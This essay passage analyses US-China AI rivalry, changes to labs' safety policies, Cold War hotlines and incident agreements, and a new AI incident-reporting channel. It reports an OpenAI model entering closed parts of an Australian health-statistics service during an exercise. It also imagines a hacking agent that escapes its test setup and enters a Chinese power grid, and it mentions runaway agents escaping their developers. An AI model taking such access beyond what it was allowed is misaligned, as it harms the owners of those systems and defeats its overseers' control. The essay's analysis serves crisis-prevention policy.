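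Competition between American companies made the threat easier to carry out. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. On 1 May seven companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). A buyer with that many alternatives can get limits removed from its contracts even without a foreign rival.

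### What the laboratories changed

AI companies have also rewritten their own promises, and three of them explained the change partly by what others were doing.

| Company and date | Change | Reason given in the policy or its announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Global competition for AI leadership, in which democracies should lead |
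| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The other developer would already have changed the level of risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Gave up its promise to stop training more capable models, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards were not ready | If careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace |

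Only Google appealed directly to rivalry between states, and it changed what its AI could be used for, not how it tests models. OpenAI's clause applies to any developer, American or foreign. To use it, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. A clause like this can still spread a bad decision, since one company's carelessness allows the next to relax its own safeguards.

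Anthropic published its new policy on the day Amodei met Hegseth, but the policy did not change the two military limits. The company still said it would delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Race models similarly predict that a developer will be careful when it has a comfortable lead. But the company could easily avoid this commitment, because people rarely agree on who is ahead.

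The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors, chiefly other American companies. OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work. Automation speeds up many tests, but it doesn't help much with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

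Companies have sometimes delayed releases for safety tests despite competition. In July 2025, when Chinese companies dominated the market for freely downloadable models, OpenAI postponed the release of one to test it further. It released the model about three weeks later. OpenAI may have taken the extra time because it could not recall the model once people had downloaded it.

### Chinese caution and Chinese deadlines

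Chinese military writers share many of these worries. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 64 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the writers doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war, and some feared the systems would cause escalation. The Communist Party has its own reason to insist on "controllable" weapons, since it wants to be sure the army obeys it.

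Official definitions can still leave many autonomous weapons outside a ban. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China listed five features of the autonomous weapons it wanted to discuss banning: they would be lethal, act without any human involvement, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, almost none would qualify, because any army would add an off switch.

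In China, pressure to deploy military AI comes from the Communist Party's leadership. The PLA's modernisation goals for 2027, its hundredth anniversary, include the use of AI. In October 2025 the party's Central Committee called for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces in the next five-year plan. A deadline like 2027 can tempt officers to report that a system is ready when it isn't. But the deadline also reflects domestic politics and the symbolism of the anniversary, so rivalry with the United States is only one of its causes.

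China requires a security assessment before many chatbots open to the public. That rule is largely about illegal content, and it exempts systems that aren't offered to the public, such as the army's own models.

The Chinese evidence therefore shows both caution and hurry, but includes no documented case of the PLA shortening a test. The lack of such a case is weak evidence of careful testing, because China has no independent auditor who publishes the number of military testers.

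### Safeguards that have survived

The Pentagon issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

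Rivalry could do the most damage through that waiver, because a race can make every need look urgent. The Barrier Removal Board's power might also extend to the directive, since it is a departmental policy rather than a statute. The January strategy doesn't mention the directive, but it requires officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new orders.

Commanders want weapons that work, and that interest is a safeguard that can't be waived like a formal rule. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to counter China by fielding thousands of autonomous drones within two years. It missed that target. During a navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another crashed into it, according to Reuters, and the Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers. Officials stopped buying software that didn't work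 even though rivalry with China had set the programme's deadline. This kind of restraint is strongest for visible faults, such as a collision. A model that misreads one intelligence report in 1,000 may look excellent for months.

Outside checks on frontier models have grown even though competition is intense. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four outside organisations. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

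These arrangements are evidence against a simple race to the bottom, in which no company would let outsiders look for reasons to slow it down. But they are voluntary, and they cover the companies' models more than how armies later use them.

### Would slowing down hand over the lead?

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about AI that automates AI development. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" that work. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

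In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers. They would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

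According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be writing rules for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a $10 million safety assessment is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but could stop a start-up. Limiting the law to the largest developers would solve much of this problem, though a newcomer would still have to pay the full cost just as it began to catch up.

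Rival chief executives might support the rules because they expect them to keep out competitors, or because each wants to slow down but fears doing so alone. Their support fits both explanations equally well, so their reaction to the burdensome parts of a bill would be more informative. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably accept paperwork but resist a government power to stop its training.

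The objection about China is harder to answer. Suppose American developers lead by six months and produce a new generation of models every six months. If they wait 75 days with each generation and Chinese developers don't wait, the lead is gone by the third. This is close to a worst case, because during the wait American developers could still sell the stronger model and use people and older models for research. Chinese developers also learn from American advances, so slowing American developers might slow them too.

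Amodei has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which could preserve a lead that American companies would then use to work on safety. In the race models, though, holding a rival back can make it either wait or gamble. In their letter, the employees avoid part of this problem by asking for tools that several countries could use. If both sides wait 75 days, neither loses its position, but each has to be able to tell whether the other is waiting, and a company's delay in using a model for internal research would be much harder to see from abroad than a missile silo.

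## Hotlines, incident agreements and other crisis measures

Governments that won't jointly slow AI development can still agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. Hotlines, notices before missile tests and rules for ships that meet at sea are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several of them. The AI channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is based on the same idea.

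### How the Cold War measures worked

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore opened a hotline in August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave leaders time to choose their words. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated.

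The line proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel later called a mistake. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and told Moscow over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

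The hotline gave leaders a way to talk, and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents added a duty to report dangerous incidents. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war, and to give notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its territory towards the other. But each government judged for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report, so a government embarrassed by an incident could easily justify keeping quiet.

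American and Soviet naval captains deliberately harassed each other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals, and barred them from aiming weapons at passing ships or shining searchlights on their bridges. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints, mostly away from the press.

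In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up risk reduction centres, which handled routine messages. One was in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Staff were on duty around the clock and exchanged notices in fixed formats. The two sides sent more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026.

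### Did they make a difference?

The naval agreement has the best record. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The two governments signed the agreement at the height of détente, so better relations could explain the first few quiet years. But by 1985 relations had been very bad for several years and both navies were large and busy, so better relations can't explain why incidents were still down, as Lehman reported. There is no complete public count of incidents, however, so the years can't be compared properly.

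The agreement was also limited because it only helped captains who wanted to avoid a collision. In February 1988, two Soviet warships followed orders to bump two American ones that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

The hotline's effect is harder to measure. Leaders use it mainly in the worst crises, so a simple count would link hotline messages with danger, and we can't observe what would have happened in June 1967 without Johnson's message. The *Liberty* case is persuasive because Johnson answered a specific question that Soviet officers were likely to ask, but it is only one case.

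A notice can also get lost after it arrives. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the warning never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they worked out that the rocket was heading out to sea.

### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

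The United States and China had copied some of these measures before they needed them, agreeing in 1998 to a hotline between their presidents and regular talks about safety at sea and in the air.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided about 110 km off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. In the first hours, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get Chinese officials to take his calls. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission.

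In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing called it a weather balloon that had blown off course, while Washington called it a spy balloon. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

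Neither failure was technical. Chinese officials may be unwilling to talk before the party leadership has settled its position, which can take days. Beijing also objects to some safety rules on principle. Many of the encounters happen near China's coast, and Chinese critics compare making American spy flights safer to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. By contrast, the Soviet navy sailed the same oceans as the American one and had as much to gain from the 1972 rules.

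In one respect, AI may be a better subject for agreement than spy flights. Companies in both countries build agents that could escape their developers' control and damage the other country, so either government might have to explain itself to the other.

### From nuclear weapons to "super intelligence"

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi made the first agreement between the two countries' leaders on military AI, a single sentence affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan). The agreement covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still supply the warning, the list of targets and the recommendation.

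In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command and control. More than 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so this one mainly shows that states without nuclear weapons want a say in the issue.

The September 2026 agreement has two parts, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of it, which differ in wording. The White House refers throughout to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text uses "AI" and puts the exchange "in November". The difference in names could matter if an incident involves a model that nobody would call superintelligent.

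The channel is meant to cover risks such as runaway agents, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (Sing Tao Daily, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The memorandum might matter more than the channel in a confrontation, because soldiers would decide whether to shoot.

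Washington set limits on its superintelligence dialogue with China from the start. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### What happened in November

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful the same day, describing talks "at a technical level" with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

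The leaders discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said more specifically that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

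The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), more than a week after the meeting neither side had explained how the military commitment would work.

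The leaders exchanged views, but by early December neither government had announced a separate session of the dialogue or an opening date for the channel. Officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

If Bessent's account is right, the commitment is much wider than the one from 2024 because it also covers conventional war. But it is weak because it only requires a human to be involved. People were involved at every stage when a chatbot's false report nearly sent American troops aboard a Chinese ship, so boarding the ship would not have broken such a rule.

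### An agent in the power grid

Suppose an American company is testing a hacking agent, and a setup mistake gives it internet access. The agent then enters the computers that control a Chinese province's power grid. A milder incident like this has already happened between allies. OpenAI said that one of its models entered closed parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

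Once a company notices an incident, it needs to know which official to tell. Noticing took OpenAI days in the Hugging Face case. Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated the channel, but his department doesn't defend power grids. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry announced in September that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the trade talks. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) reported that when a journalist asked in October when the new dialogue would meet and who would attend, the foreign ministry referred him to an unnamed "competent department". EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

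If the call gets through anyway, the company could send a log of the agent's actions, with times and internet addresses. If the log matches the grid operator's own records, engineers in China can be fairly sure that this agent was the intruder. They can't tell from the log whether somebody ordered the intrusion, because an intelligence agency could run an operation through a company's test system and keep the resulting log. The log also can't rule out a second agent that the company hasn't found.

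Each side would also hold back the evidence that the other most wants:

- The Americans would not want to hand over the model, its instructions or the full test, which might show what American hacking tools can do. If the agent used an unknown software flaw, American spies might be using the same one.
- The Chinese would not want to say which machines the agent reached or when they noticed it. That would give a possible enemy a map of the grid and a measure of its defences.

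A spy agency caught in a deliberate intrusion could claim that the intrusion was a test that got out of control, which would make notices sent through the channel less reliable. In a hypothetical set of 100 intrusions, 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate. If companies notice and report 60 of the accidents in time, and half of the deliberate intruders send a false notice, 10 of the 70 notices are false.

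| | Notice sent | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 60 | 20 |
| Deliberate intrusions | 10 | 10 |

Without a channel, the victim would put the chance of a deliberate intrusion at 20%. With one, the estimate falls to 14% after a notice (10 of 70 cases) and rises to 33% after silence (10 of 30), although the other two thirds of silent cases are accidents that the company hasn't noticed. If every deliberate intruder sent a false notice, 25% of notices would be false, so receiving one would raise the victim's estimate above 20%.

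Timing helps to separate honest notices from false ones. A spy who reports an intrusion before the victim finds it gives up secret access, so an early notice is much more believable than one that arrives after the victim complains. But a government might invent an intrusion to make its rival disconnect part of the grid, or to see which machines the rival's engineers rush to inspect.

Many Chinese models are free to download, so a criminal in a third country could use one to attack an American power grid without Beijing's knowledge. Bessent has spoken of each government reporting serious incidents involving "its" models. It isn't clear whether that includes copies that the developer can't monitor or shut down.

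As with the 1987 centres, each country could name one office, staffed at all hours, and agree on a fixed form for the first message, stating when the intrusion began, which addresses the agent used, what it changed and whether it has stopped. The Norwegian rocket incident is a reason to send the message to the grid's own engineers too, since a notice that stays in a ministry won't help the people watching the screens. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for the two sides to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a government that fails to report. The consequences for failing to report would be the hardest to agree on, because a government can always say that it didn't know about the incident.

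### Counting missiles and counting chips

Governments can check limits on missiles because missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. Under New START, each missile had its own identification number, and inspectors could visit bases at short notice to compare the missiles there with the declared list. Limits on AI models would be harder to check because a model is a file that a developer can copy in hours and store anywhere, and military models are hard to tell from civilian ones.

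Most proposals for getting round this count the computer chips instead, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large training run.
2. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model.
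3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints match a declared run, by repeating small parts of it.

Random checks can detect even a small hidden training run. If a developer uses 1% of the chips at a large site for one, inspecting 300 random chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used for it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if the run is at a site that the inspectors don't know about, the chance is zero. The system therefore depends on tracking every chip, and the two governments would have to start with the millions already sold. Developers also keep learning to train capable models with less computing power, so any fixed computing threshold would cover fewer dangerous models each year.

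Counting chips can limit how models are made but does little to limit how armies use them. Inspectors could not confirm that a command bunker is free of AI, because a useful model may fit on one ordinary computer.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement avoided this difficulty by limiting what ships did near each other rather than their number or equipment. It needed no inspectors, because the crew of the other ship saw any violation. A similar rule for AI might forbid AI agents from entering the other side's nuclear command networks or sending commands to its power stations. The victim could at least sometimes detect a breach, but it would still have to work out who was responsible, which was rarely in doubt at sea.

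### Modest steps or binding limits?

Lonergan defends this modest approach. She thinks people should not judge the dialogue and channel as arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification, would not restrain either country's AI development and would leave the balance of power unchanged. She sees them as ways to help rivals understand each other better, which might reduce accidental and inadvertent escalation. Their limits also make them acceptable to governments that intend to keep racing. Bessent defended the military commitment by saying that it had nothing to do with competition.

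The brevity of the channel's terms is harder to defend. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria for reporting and responding, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

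Supporters of binding limits can point out that a warning about an incident does not prevent it. Abiri (2026) makes this argument in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese magazine *Caixin*, and wants China and the United States to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The Cold War offers a good parallel. In the 1980s, American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes, and a hotline could not lengthen that time. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed three months after the agreement on risk reduction centres, removed the Pershings and the Soviet missiles they were meant to counter. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, with inspectors watching.

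An agent that can shut down a substation within seconds of entering it poses a similar problem, because the harm would happen before either government could call the other. Limiting what agents may do without approval would help more than notifying the other side. But the missile treaty worked because each side could count the missiles the other destroyed, and it took years of bargaining between two governments that wanted a deal. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said on the day he met Xi that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. For now, a binding treaty is not a realistic alternative to the channel.

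Critics of modest measures also worry that they create a false sense of security. Leaders could cite the talks as a reason to delay stricter safeguards at home, or commanders could take more risks because they trust the hotline. The Cold War evidence is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963 and still signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that summer. Their arsenals then kept growing for two decades, although nobody can say that the hotline caused this.

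The more immediate danger with the AI channel is that one side waits for a call that the other doesn't realise it should make. The governments could reduce that danger cheaply by practising. American and Soviet operators tested the Moscow hotline every hour, taking turns to send a message. Washington and Beijing could do the same, and could also run a few simulated incidents each year to find out whether messages reach the right engineers and how quickly they reply.
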